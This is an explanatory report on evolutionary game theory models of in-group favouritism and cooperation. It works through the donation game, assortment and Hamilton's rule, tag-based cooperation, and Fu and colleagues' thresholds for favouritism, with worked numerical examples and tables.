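# In-group and out-group preferences in evolutionary games and the evolution of cooperation

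## What does it mean to treat one's own group differently in an evolutionary game?

In-group favouritism is the tendency to cooperate more readily with members of one's own group than with outsiders. People show it towards those who share their ethnicity, religion or party, and experimenters can produce it by sorting strangers into meaningless groups, as Fu, Tarnita and colleagues (2012) note in *Evolution of in-group favoritism*. In their review of the mathematical work, *Evolutionary models of in-group favoritism*, Masuda and Fu (2015) list in-group bias, tag-based cooperation, parochial altruism and ethnocentrism as names that different fields use for it or for something close to it.

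Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members earn payoffs by interacting, and in which types that earn more leave more copies. Researchers studying favouritism with it ask only under what conditions behaviour that depends on the partner's group becomes more common. A "preference" in these models is just a probability of acting in a certain way, which an individual inherits or copies. It need not involve any feelings about others.

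### The donation game, selection and mutation

Most of the models use the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give a partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. All the examples below use b = 3 and c = 1, which give an individual these payoffs from one meeting:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cooperates | 2 | −1 |
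| Individual defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Yet two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 50 of 101 individuals cooperate and everyone meets everyone else. A cooperator meets 49 cooperators among the 100 others and averages 3 × 0.49 − 1 = 0.47 per meeting. A defector meets 50 cooperators and averages 3 × 0.50 = 1.50.

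Selection turns that gap in payoff into a change in the number of individuals using each strategy. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes a process in which, at each step, a random individual dies and the offspring of another, picked in proportion to its fitness, replaces it. Fitness is 1 + βF, where F is the payoff from the game and β is the intensity of selection. The same process also describes learning, with a random individual reconsidering its behaviour and imitating another picked in proportion to fitness. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) uses a variant in which one individual compares its payoff π₁ with another's payoff π₂ and copies the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(π₁ − π₂))). With β = 1, the cooperator above, whose payoff is 0.47, copies the defector, whose payoff is 1.50,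 about 74% of the time. With β = 0.01, it does so 50.3% of the time, which is almost an even chance.

Weak selection is the limit in which β goes to zero. Payoffs then affect reproduction or imitation only slightly, the equations become close to linear, and exact formulas become possible. Nowak and colleagues defend the assumption for humans by arguing that people rarely have everything at stake in one game. This argument fits everyday favours better than organisms whose survival depends on a single act of help. Results under weak selection also do not always hold under strong selection. In the simulations of Fu and colleagues, raising β first increased in-group favouritism and, past a threshold, reduced it.

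With probability u, a newcomer mutates, taking a random strategy instead of copying its parent's or teacher's. In models with groups, it may also take a random group label with probability v. The formulas usually depend on these probabilities multiplied by the population size N, so theorists work with the rescaled rates μ = Nu and ν = Nv. Mutation prevents a finite population from becoming permanently uniform, so one can ask how common each strategy is over a very long run. Selection "favours" one of n strategies if its long-run share exceeds 1/n, which for cooperation against defection means more than half. A favoured strategy may still be absent for long stretches.

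### Structured populations

In a well-mixed population, any two individuals are equally likely to meet. When such a population is large and selection is weak, cooperation is the more common strategy only if the two payoffs in the cooperator's row of the table add up to more than the two in the defector's row. The cooperator's payoffs add up to 1 and the defector's to 3, so defection is more common.

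In a structured population, some individuals are more likely to meet than others. They may play only their neighbours on a grid, play those they are linked to in a network, or belong to groups and play mostly inside them. Nowak and colleagues show that, for weak selection and two strategies, one number, the structure coefficient σ, captures how the structure affects which strategy is more common. It multiplies the payoffs that individuals earn against others with the same strategy, so cooperation now needs 2σ − 1 > 3 + 0σ, or σ > 2. For any b and c the condition is b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1).

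Well-mixed populations have σ = 1. On a large network where everybody has k neighbours, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), provided that mutation is rare and that the neighbours of a dead individual compete to fill its place. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation does well on a ring, where each individual has two neighbours and σ = 3, but not on a square grid, where each has four and σ = 5/3. The value of σ also depends on how individuals reproduce. If they first compete to reproduce and the winner's offspring then replaces a random neighbour, σ is 1 on every such network.

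The cooperators on the ring help all their neighbours without distinguishing between them. They succeed because offspring and imitators stay nearby, so cooperators end up living among other cooperators. Population structure therefore changes who meets whom even when nobody has a preference, and a model of group bias has to distinguish population structure from preference.

### Choosing to interact and choosing to help

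When two individuals meet, each one's decisions about whether to interact and whether to cooperate can depend on the other's group. Each agrees to interact with probability w_in if the partner is an insider and w_out if the partner is an outsider. In most models of this kind, the interaction goes ahead only if both agree. Each then cooperates with probability x_in towards an insider and x_out towards an outsider. In-group favouritism in the strict sense means that x_in exceeds x_out. Out-group avoidance means declining to interact with outsiders.

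*Symmetry-based reciprocity*, a study of how animals with limited cognition might reciprocate, makes the same distinction between partner-control models, in which an individual responds to its partner by helping or not helping, and partner-choice models, in which it chooses whom to interact with. It classifies the earlier tag models as partner control. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) compares the two responses. Agents can stop interacting with outsiders, and so lose whatever help a large population might have offered, or they can make cooperation depend on the partner's group, in which case selection increases cooperation within groups and reduces it between them.

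If an outsider would help, an individual earns 0 by refusing to interact, 2 by accepting and helping, and 3 by accepting and defecting. If the outsider would not help, the same choices earn 0, −1 and 0. In a single donation game, then, refusing never earns more than accepting and defecting. Refusing is better only for an individual already committed to helping, who avoids losing 1 by staying away from a defector, or when contact lowers the payoff in some other way.

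Four versions of Mara, who lives in one of two villages, illustrate the distinction. Interacting means working beside someone for a day, and helping means lending that person a tool, which lowers the lender's payoff by 1 and raises the borrower's by 3. Everyone Mara meets is willing to work with her, and the last column assumes that outsiders always lend.

| Mara's conduct | w_in, w_out | x_in, x_out | Chance that she helps an insider, an outsider she meets | Her payoff per outsider met |
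|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids outsiders, helps all she works with | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.81, 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Works with anyone, favours insiders | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.81, 0.27 | 2.43 |
| Avoids outsiders and favours insiders | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.81, 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Seeks out outsiders, favours insiders | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.27, 0.27 | 2.43 |

The avoider and the favourer both help 81% of the insiders and 27% of the outsiders they meet, so an observer who counted only the tools that Mara lends could not distinguish them. But the favourer earns almost four times as much from outsiders, because she still turns up to borrow from them. In the last row the two biases cancel, and the same observer would report that Mara treats everyone alike.

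None of the four harms outsiders. Withholding help leaves an outsider where he was, whereas an attack leaves him worse off, and usually the attacker too. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* warns that people often confuse in-group favouritism with out-group prejudice, meaning hostility to outsiders. As an example of real hostility in nature, Traulsen and Nowak mention ant workers that kill queens lacking a particular gene. A model in which x_out falls to zero does not explain such behaviour, because its individuals have no way to harm others.

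### Three senses of "asymmetric"

Writers on this subject call a bias asymmetric for three unrelated reasons. One concerns the link between an individual's two preferences. In the basic model of *The Evolution of Homophily* (Fu, Nowak and colleagues, 2012), a study of why individuals interact with others like themselves, someone who chooses insiders with probability w_in chooses outsiders with probability w_out = 1 − w_in. A person with w_in = 0.8 must then have w_out = 0.2, and no one can be likely to choose both groups or unlikely to choose either. In an extension of the model, the researchers let the two numbers evolve separately, so any pair of values is possible, including (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0).

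Groups may also differ in size, and size alone changes how often insiders meet. Suppose 80 people wear red, 20 wear blue, and all meet at random. About 80% of a red person's meetings are with reds, but only 19% of a blue person's are with blues. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a survey of ways to measure mixing, raises this problem with the E-I index, which compares the number of links between groups with the number inside them and runs from −1 (all inside) to +1 (all between). If every one of these 100 people had a link to every other, the index would be about −0.35, which looks like a clear preference for one's own group. With two groups of 50 it would be almost exactly zero. Observed mixing is therefore poor evidence of w_in and w_out unless one adjusts for the opportunities to meet members of each group.

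Finally, one group may be more biased than another. Avin, Daltrophe and colleagues (2017) model this in *Assortative Mixing Equilibria in Social Network Games* by letting a majority and a minority each set the bias of its own members. When an interaction needs the consent of both sides, such differences are hard for an outsider to detect. If reds accept blues 90% of the time and blues accept reds 10% of the time, only 9% of their meetings lead to an interaction, so the tolerant group is as cut off from the other as the intolerant one. Fu and colleagues use a two-group example in which both sizes and biases differ, so the three senses can occur together, but a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

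### Notation

The original papers use the same letters for different things. For example, p and q stand for different decisions in two of the most important papers, which overlapping teams published in the same year. From here on, this report uses the symbols in the second column below.

| Quantity | Symbol | Fu and colleagues on favouritism | Fu and colleagues on homophily | Nowak and colleagues |
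|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of helping an insider, an outsider | x_in, x_out | p, q | none | none |
| Chance of agreeing to interact with an insider, an outsider | w_in, w_out | everyone plays everyone | p, 1 − p; later p, q | none |
| Intensity of selection | β | β | β | w |
| Benefit of receiving help | b | b | none; b is the payoff from meeting a different type | b |
| Rescaled mutation rate of the group label | ν = Nv | Nv | Nv | 2Nv |

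The letter w can denote the intensity of selection, and in one extension of the homophily model it denotes the chance that individuals automatically interact with their own type. In this report, w always has a subscript and means a willingness to interact.

### From green beards to two separate preferences

The idea of helping by recognisable group began as a thought experiment about genes. Sigmund (2009), in *Sympathy and similarity*, traces it to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who in 1964 imagined a "supergene" that gives its bearer a visible trait, the ability to recognise that trait in others, and the urge to help those who have it, even at a cost. Richard Dawkins named the idea after his example of such a trait, a green beard, but thought it implausible that one gene could have all three effects. Biologists have since found a few genes that come close. In a social amoeba, a single gene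 makes a surface protein by which cells stick to other cells that carry it. The protein serves as the trait, the means of recognition and the help, so a cell can hardly display the trait without helping.

Most badges are easier to fake. If individuals can have the beard without helping, bearded defectors receive help, give none and spread. Theorists therefore turned to tags, visible markers that don't themselves affect fitness, and asked whether cooperation could survive when defectors can carry them too. In the model of Traulsen and Nowak there are K tags, and cooperators help only those who share theirs. Red cooperators prosper until red defectors appear and take over. Later a cooperator with a blue tag arises among the red defectors. Alone it has no advantage, but if chance produces a few more, they help one another and spread until blue defectors appear. Over the long run, cooperators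 are more common than defectors if b/c > 1 + 2u/v. Here u is the rate of mutations that change only behaviour, and v is the rate of those that change both behaviour and tag. If all mutations are equally likely, the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). When b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators and defectors are equally common with two tags, and cooperators are more common with three or more.

That result depends heavily on how mutation works. If separate genes encode the tag and the behaviour, double changes are rare and the required benefit becomes very large. Traulsen and Nowak think equal mutation rates are reasonable for culture, where someone who has given up on red cooperation may well try blue cooperation. Sigmund describes a later model in which every individual's tag is a whole number and cooperators again help only those with the same number. Under the best conditions, this model requires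 a benefit-to-cost ratio slightly above 2.

Both models fix x_out at zero. They can show when cooperation among insiders survives, but not why outsiders get nothing, because the modeller decides that in advance. Fu and colleagues made this criticism in their paper on favouritism, adding that people in experiments cooperate less with outsiders than with insiders, but at a rate well above zero. Some grid simulations of the 2000s had already given agents a separate rule for outsiders, but it allowed only full cooperation or none. Fu and colleagues let x_in and x_out each take any value from 0 to 1 and evolve independently, in a model where individuals also move between groups. Their population can contain universal cooperators (1, 1), universal defectors (0, 0), individuals who help only outsiders (0, 1) and everything in between. The homophily paper, published five months later, did the same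 for the willingness to interact.

Once outsiders can receive help, parochialism, the strategy of helping every insider and no outsider, is no longer clearly the best strategy. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, call favouritism a puzzle because it is not easily stable in evolution. The running example shows this difficulty with two large groups of equal size whose members all meet at random. If everyone helps everyone, each earns 2 per meeting. If everyone is parochial, each earns 2 from insiders and nothing from outsiders, an average of 1. A universal cooperator among parochial players earns only 0.5 because she helps outsiders who never help her, so the bias does protect parochial players from being too generous. But a defector among them earns 1.5 because he receives the same help from his own group as everyone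 else and gives none. Knowing who belongs to which group does not remove that advantage; cooperators must also meet other cooperators more often than defectors do.

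## Why can choosing partners by group help cooperators at all?

Assortment, written r, measures how much more often cooperators meet cooperators than defectors do. Let P_C be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and P_D the chance that a defector's partner does, so that r = P_C − P_D. In the donation game a cooperator earns bP_C − c per meeting on average, and a defector earns bP_D. The difference is b(P_C − P_D) − c, so cooperators out-earn defectors exactly when

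rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 1/3. In the well-mixed population of 101 described earlier, r was slightly negative (−0.01) because individuals never meet themselves.

### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (working paper 2001, journal version 2003), Bergstrom named this quantity the index of assortativity and linked it to W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection. Under Hamilton's rule, which has the same form, a gene for helping relatives spreads if rb > c, where r is now the coefficient of relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

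*Evolution of Social Behavior* (Bergstrom 2002) works through a simple case in which the two meanings of r coincide. Each child copies the behaviour of one parent, picked at random, and parents pair up regardless of behaviour. Half the time, two full siblings copy the same parent and behave alike. Otherwise they copy different parents, and their behaviours are independent. If a share y of the population cooperates, a cooperator's sibling cooperates with probability 1/2 + y/2 and a defector's sibling with probability y/2. The difference is 1/2 for any y. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping therefore succeeds between full siblings but not between half siblings.

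*Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* (Boyd and Schonmann, 2019) restates Hamilton's reasoning that when individuals interact at random, the benefits of help do not change the relative success of helpers and non-helpers, while the costs always fall on helpers. Kinship is one way to direct more of the benefits to helpers, but the condition rb > c holds whatever the source of the assortment. Bergstrom also expresses this condition as a rule of thumb that individuals should act as if their partner will copy them with probability r and will otherwise behave like a random member of the population.

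The condition rb > c assumes that benefits and costs add up, as they do in the donation game. If two cooperators who meet each gain an extra d, the condition becomes rb + dP_C > c. *Redefining Fitness* derives this version for effects on growth rates.

### What group bias contributes

People can prefer insiders without being able to recognise cooperators. Suppose two groups of equal size have shares y₁ and y₂ of cooperators, with mean y. Everyone, cooperator or defector, has a share (1 + h)/2 of their interactions with insiders and the rest with outsiders. At h = 0 there is no bias, and at h = 1 the groups never mix. If people meet at random and both must agree to interact, h = (w_in² − w_out²)/(w_in² + w_out²), where w_in and w_out are the probabilities of accepting an insider and an outsider. If everyone accepts 90% of insiders and 30% of outsiders, as Mara did when she avoided outsiders,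 then h = 0.8.

A member of group 1 meets a cooperator with probability

y₁(1 + h)/2 + y₂(1 − h)/2 = y + h(y₁ − y₂)/2,

and a member of group 2 with probability y − h(y₁ − y₂)/2. Bias thus raises the chance of meeting a cooperator in the more cooperative group and lowers it by the same amount in the other. It does so for defectors as well as cooperators, so any advantage to cooperators has to come from where they live. A share y₁/2y of all cooperators belongs to group 1 and y₂/2y to group 2. Averaging over the two groups gives

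P_C = y + h(y₁ − y₂)²/4y.

For defectors the shares are (1 − y₁)/2(1 − y) and (1 − y₂)/2(1 − y), which gives

P_D = y − h(y₁ − y₂)²/4(1 − y).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

r = hF, where F = (y₁ − y₂)²/(4y(1 − y)).

F is the fraction of the variation in behaviour that lies between the groups rather than within them. It is 0 when both groups have the same share of cooperators and 1 when one group is all cooperators and the other is all defectors.

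Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 cooperate, so F = 0.36. At h = 0.5, three quarters of all interactions are with insiders. Cooperators then meet cooperators 59% of the time and defectors meet them 41% of the time, so r = 0.18 and b/c must exceed about 5.6. Complete segregation doubles r to 0.36 and lowers the requirement to about 2.8. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors only if more than 96% of all interactions are with insiders.

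| Cooperators in group 1, group 2 | F | b/c needed at h = 0.5 | b/c needed at h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.36 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.04 | 50 | 25 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | no ratio is enough | no ratio is enough |

Group bias helps cooperators only if group membership predicts behaviour. In the last row, cooperators gain nothing even if people refuse all contact with outsiders, because half of the insiders they meet are defectors. F also depends on the square of the gap in behaviour between the groups, so modest gaps contribute very little. If h is negative, meaning people seek out the other group, r is also negative and cooperators do worse than under random mixing.

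Real groups often differ less than those in the second row. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) compared the answers of 759 Kenyan herders on 49 social norms. Averaged over the norms, F ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between pairs of ethnic groups, and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group. If cooperation varied as much as the average norm, complete segregation would help cooperators only if b/c exceeded 4.7 in the most distinct pair of ethnic groups, and 17 in the most distinct pair of clans or sections. A single norm can differ more than the average. Genes differ far less. Handley and Mathew cite a study of 27 neighbouring Congolese ethnic groups in which the largest genetic F was 0.002, which would require a b/c above 500. It is therefore much more plausible that a preference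 for insiders supports cooperation that people learn than cooperation that they inherit genetically.

F also changes as cooperation spreads. Bergstrom considers people who carry imperfect labels of their own type, "cooperator" or "defector", and who all want partners labelled "cooperator". Those with that label pair up with one another, which leaves the rest to pair among themselves, so the labels divide people into two completely segregated groups. If the labels are right 90% of the time and half of the population cooperates, r is 0.64. If 99% cooperate, r is only about 0.07, because most of those labelled "defector" are then mislabelled cooperators. With the same label accuracy, b = 3 and c = 1, the population settles at about 92% cooperators, provided that it starts with more than about 8%. This model assumes that labels depend, however imperfectly, on behaviour, which is not true of most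 tags.

### Why the link between group and behaviour decays

Members of the same group face the same mix of partners whether they cooperate or not. A defector therefore always earns c more than a cooperator of his own group, even when rb > c. The payoffs in the example with shares of 80% and 20%, complete segregation, b = 3 and c = 1 are:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
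| Cooperator | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.04 |
| Defector | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 |

Cooperators earn 1 less than defectors in each group but 0.08 more overall, because four fifths of them live in the richer group. Whether this advantage makes cooperation spread depends on whom people imitate. If they copy only members of their own group, and the groups keep their sizes, cooperation declines in both. Under weak selection, the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls at the same proportional rate in each group. By the time group 1 is down to 50% cooperators, group 2 is down to about 6%. F has then dropped to 0.24, so even with complete segregation, cooperators out-earn defectors only if b/c is above 4.1. The condition rb > c compares average earnings at one moment, and it can stop holding if r falls.

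The defectors in group 1 carry the cooperators' tag. They may be cooperators who changed their behaviour and kept the tag, or outsiders who adopted the tag without the behaviour. Either way, insiders cannot tell them from cooperators. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a tag model that Hales proposed in 2000, in which clusters of individuals with the same tag compete and those with many cooperators reproduce fastest. Once mutation puts a defector into such a cluster, defectors soon take it over, as in Traulsen and Nowak's model, and the cluster dies out. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) therefore does not class tag-based cooperation as an equilibrium. A tag is independent of its bearer's policy, so defecting remains the better choice whatever the tags, and cooperation persists only while the mix of tags and behaviours keeps changing.

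How fast the tags and the behaviour change turns out to matter a great deal. Kroumi (2026), in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces*, calculated this for a large population under weak selection. An individual's tag consists of one or more traits, each with a limited number of values arranged in a circle. Everyone meets everyone, and a cooperator helps with a probability that shrinks as the distance between the two tags grows. Strategy and tag mutate independently, so a defector may have any tag. The more sharply cooperators discriminate, the lower the b/c that they need, and the best case for them is to help only exact matches. For that case, and with μ = 1, or one random strategy per N births, Kroumi's formula gives these thresholds:

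| Tag mutations per N births (ν) | b/c needed with two tags | b/c needed with unlimited tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 45 | 1.1 |

When tags rarely change, two individuals may share a tag even though their last common ancestor lived long ago, and either lineage may have switched strategy since. Faster tag change makes a shared tag better evidence of recent common descent, and so of a common strategy. With only two tags, faster change helps up to a point, beyond which lineages switch between the tags so often that most matches are accidental. If there are so many tags that separate lineages never arrive at the same one by chance, faster change always helps. Strategy mutation only hurts cooperators. With unlimited tags and a tag mutation rate of ν = 2, raising the strategy mutation rate μ from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 2.2 to 3.8.

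Kroumi relates these results to an old dispute. Roberts and Sherratt objected to an early model by Riolo and colleagues, in which similar individuals cooperate, arguing that similarity is useless as a guide if it does not reliably predict cooperation. Riolo and colleagues defended the model. Kroumi's thresholds support the substance of the objection, since they grow without limit as the tag loses its connection with the strategy. But they stay finite as long as some connection remains, so an unreliable tag makes cooperation harder rather than impossible. A single division into "us" and "them" still sets a high threshold, since even the lowest of the three values in the two-tag column is above 10.

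### What can renew the link

One way to help keep the groups different is for players to copy the group label along with the strategy. If a defector in group 2 imitates a successful cooperator from group 1 but keeps his own label, the two groups become more alike. If he also takes her label, he adds a cooperator to group 1.

Another is local reproduction, in which offspring or imitators stay close to those they take after and interact locally, so cooperators tend to have other cooperators around them. *Positive negative selective assortment* distinguishes structural assortment, which doesn't require individuals to inspect potential partners, from selective assortment, in which they inspect several and pick one by strategy or by some reliable sign of it. *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri, 2021) assumes that people are matched directly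 by strategy, which removes the need for groups to differ.

Movement between groups can reduce or create differences between them. If the two groups in the example exchange a random tenth of their members, and the migrants keep their habits, the shares of cooperators go from 80% and 20% to 74% and 26%, and F falls from 0.36 to 0.23 in a single round. Migrants who adopt their new group's customs do not have this effect, which is why, according to Handley and Mathew, cultural differences can survive migration that erodes genetic differences. Movement can create differences if people leave failing groups for successful ones, or if they set up new groups small enough to contain only cooperators by chance.

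In John Maynard Smith's haystack model, which Bergstrom retells, two random mice found a colony in each haystack every year. Their descendants breed there until the harvest, when the survivors scatter and mix. Aggressive mice eliminate timid ones wherever they share a haystack, but a haystack with only timid founders produces 1 + K times as many mice as any other. Yearly mixing keeps putting some timid mice together in haystacks without aggressive ones. Timidity spreads through the whole population if K is above 1 and the initial share of timid mice is above 1/K; otherwise it disappears. For cooperation to spread this way, new groups must form repeatedly, and the most cooperative ones must grow much faster than the rest before aggression or defection enters them.

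## When does selection favour helping one's own group more than others?

Defectors can spread within a cooperative group, so group bias can help cooperators for long only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups. In the model of Fu and colleagues, two of the processes described above do this together. Imitators copy a person's group as well as her behaviour, and people occasionally move to a random group. Because x_in and x_out evolve separately, the model also shows how selection affects the treatment of outsiders.

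### How the model works

The population consists of N individuals in M groups. Each individual belongs to exactly one group, and a group can be empty. Evolution repeats these steps:

1. Everyone plays the donation game with everyone else, helping insiders with probability x_in and outsiders with probability x_out.
2. Individuals leave offspring, or attract imitators, in proportion to their payoffs.
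3. A newcomer copies both the strategy and the group of its parent or teacher.
4. With probability u the newcomer instead takes a random pair (x_in, x_out), and with probability v it lands in a random group.

Nobody can refuse an interaction, so w_in and w_out are both 1.

Suppose ten parochial players form a red group and ninety defectors form a blue one, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each red earns 2 from each of the other nine reds, for a total of 18, and each blue earns nothing. Players therefore imitate reds, and the red group grows. But if one of the ten reds stops helping, he earns 27 while the other nine drop to 15. He is then the most likely to be imitated, and his imitators join the red group as defectors. A red helper who happens to move to an empty green group no longer helps these defectors. Anyone who copies her becomes a green helper, and the cycle starts again.

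### The line between favoured and disfavoured strategies

Every strategy is a point in a square, with x_in on the horizontal axis and x_out on the vertical axis. Fu and colleagues proved that, under weak selection, a straight line divides the square:

x_out = K(x_in − 1/2) + 1/2.

Selection makes strategies below the line more common than they would be by chance, and strategies above it less common. The line always passes through (1/2, 1/2), and its slope K depends on b/c, the number of groups and the two rescaled mutation rates μ and ν. K can be any negative number but never exceeds 1.

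If K is above 0, selection favours maximal favouritism, (1, 0), more than any other strategy, and the population's average x_in is above one half. If K is between −1 and 0, universal defection, (0, 0), does best. Average x_in is then below one half but still above average x_out, so some favouritism remains. If K is below −1, universal defection still does best, but individuals help outsiders more than insiders on average.

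Average x_out is below one half in all three cases because everyone meets everyone, so helpers as a whole meet no more helpers than defectors do. If copying makes insiders more alike than two random people, it must make outsiders less alike. Help for insiders then goes disproportionately to people who share the habit of helping, and help for outsiders to people who lack it.

Universal cooperation, (1, 1), lies above the line for every K below 1, and universal defection lies below it. Selection therefore favours defectors even where it favours parochial players more strongly.

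### The two thresholds

For a large population with rare strategy mutation, K is above 0, and maximal favouritism does best, if

b/c > [ν(ν + 2)² + M(ν² + 3ν + 3)] / [(M − 1)ν(ν + 2)].

K is above −1, so that there is at least some favouritism, if

b/c > [ν(ν + 2)² − (M/2)(ν³ + 3ν² + ν − 3)] / [(M − 1)ν(ν + 2)].

Tarnita, Antal and colleagues (2009) had already derived the first condition, in *Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations*, for cooperators who interact only with members of their own group. (They define ν as 2Nv because they replace the whole population at once.) Letting x_out evolve does not change the condition for selection to favour helping insiders because, under weak selection, the effects of meeting insiders and outsiders are separate and add up. The same expression also appears in a model of homophily.

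Writing T for the first threshold, the two conditions together imply a short formula for the slope:

K = (b/c − T) / (b/c + ν + 2).

Under weak selection, K also equals the amount by which average x_in exceeds one half, divided by the amount by which average x_out falls below one half. The table shows what this means for M = 10, and its last column uses the running example of b = 3 and c = 1.

| Random moves per N births (ν) | Pairs that share a group | b/c needed for some favouritism | b/c needed for maximal favouritism | K |
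|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 7.8 | 17.7 | −2.9 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 1.0 | 4.5 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 33% | any | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 13% | any | 4.7 | −0.05 |

Maximal favouritism does best at ν = 3, but K is only 0.11, meaning that average x_out falls about nine times as far below one half as average x_in rises above it. Because K never exceeds 1, the bias that evolves in this model always consists more of withholding help from outsiders than of giving extra help to insiders. *The positives of playing favorites*, a Harvard Gazette report on the study, presents favouritism as critical to a high level of cooperation that benefits the whole. That is doubtful at ν = 3, where two thirds of all pairs belong to different groups, so the total amount of help probably falls.

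In the first row, paradoxically, outsiders fare better than insiders. Cooperation is not advantageous there, and 92% of pairs share a group. Helping insiders therefore lowers an individual's payoff in almost every meeting, while the habit of helping outsiders rarely comes into play. Selection acts strongly against the first habit and only weakly against the second, so random mutation keeps the second closer to a frequency of one half. Because selection still opposes helping outsiders, no attraction to other groups evolves, although Harvard Gazette describes members of rigid groups as starting to cooperate with them.

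Fu and colleagues point out that their populations, like people in experiments, favour their own group but also help outsiders a good deal. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the help for outsiders comes from mutation. New strategies are random, with an average x_out of one half, and weak selection moves the average only a little. A model with a different distribution of new strategies would produce a different amount of help.

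### Why an intermediate rate of changing groups is best

The threshold for maximal favouritism falls from 17.7 to 2.1 as ν increases from 0.1 to 3, then rises to 4.7 at ν = 30. With b = 3 and c = 1, K is positive only if ν is between about 0.95 and 14.

Tarnita and colleagues' formula for how often two individuals share a group explains both ends of the curve. With probability 1/(1 + ν), neither line of descent has made a random move since their last common ancestor, so both individuals still belong to that ancestor's group. Otherwise they share a group only by chance, with probability 1/M.

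At ν = 0.1, about 99% of pairs in the same group share it by inheritance, so the label reliably indicates common descent. But almost everybody has the same label, so helping insiders is nearly the same as helping everyone, and defectors receive the help too. At ν = 30, groups are small and numerous enough to distinguish people, but three quarters of the matches within them are coincidental. A helper then gives most of her help to people who have no more in common with her than a stranger does. At ν = 3, only a third of pairs share a group, and 77% of those matches are inherited.

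The threshold itself splits into two parts that correspond to these problems:

T = (ν + 2)/(M − 1) + [M/(M − 1)] × (ν² + 3ν + 3)/[ν(ν + 2)].

The first part, which reflects accidental matches, grows with ν, from 0.2 at ν = 0.1 to 0.6 at ν = 3 and 3.6 at ν = 30. The second, which reflects crowding into one group, shrinks from 17.5 to 1.6 and then 1.1 at the same values of ν.

Strategy mutation only hurts cooperators and has no such optimum, as in the model of Kroumi. With M = 10 and ν = 3, the version of the formula that allows any strategy mutation rate gives a threshold T of 2.1 when μ is close to zero, 2.6 at μ = 1 and 4.2 at μ = 4. Even when strategy mutation is rare, T stays above 1 for any ν and M. In the model of *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026), where tags vary by degree, the threshold is also finite but above 1 when strategy mutation is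 rare.

### More groups, stronger bias

Having more groups lowers both thresholds, because people who move at random are less likely to land among any particular set of helpers. If ν takes its best value for each number of groups, the thresholds for maximal favouritism are:

| Groups (M) | Best ν | Lowest b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
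| 100 | 10.7 | 1.2 |

When there are many groups, the best ν is close to the square root of M, and the lowest threshold is close to 1 + 2/√M. Having only two groups supports cooperation poorly, as did having only two tags in Kroumi's model.

Belonging to several groups can also make it easier for cooperation to evolve. In a model by Tarnita and colleagues, each individual can belong to several of ten sets, and cooperators help only those who share a minimum number of sets with them. In a population of 100, cooperation requires b/c above 2.17 at best when each individual belongs to one set. When each belongs to five, the threshold is 7.94 if cooperators help anyone who shares at least one set, but 1.16 if they help only those who share all five. There are 252 ways to choose five sets from ten, so requiring a complete match works like having 252 separate groups.

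Fu and colleagues derive two predictions from the effect of M. Laboratory experiments, most of which divide people into two groups, should find stronger bias with more groups, and people who grew up in communities with many possible groups should be more biased than others. The first prediction follows fairly directly if participants can change groups. The second is less certain, because the number of groups matters mainly where people move between them often. Going from 10 groups to 100 lowers the threshold only from 17.7 to 15.9 at ν = 0.1, but from 4.7 to 1.4 at ν = 30. A town with many ethnic groups that nobody can join or leave is therefore not a good test of the second prediction.

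### What the simulations show

The thresholds hold for vanishingly weak selection, so Fu and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 individuals with b = 1, averaging each run over two billion time steps. With β = 0.005 and, in most runs, four groups, the most common strategies clustered near either universal defection or maximal favouritism. The line from the formula closely matched the simulated distributions. Higher costs and more frequent strategy mutation moved the population towards defection. Favouritism increased with the number of groups and was highest when individuals changed groups at an intermediate rate.

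These simulations favoured cooperators. In the runs that varied the number of groups, the cost was 0.1 and the benefit was ten times that. Mutation in these runs was frequent, with u = 0.04 and v = 0.06, or μ = 4 and ν = 6. For four groups, the general formula gives a threshold benefit-to-cost ratio of about 6.5, compared with 4.25 if strategy mutation were rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, the ratio would be below both thresholds.

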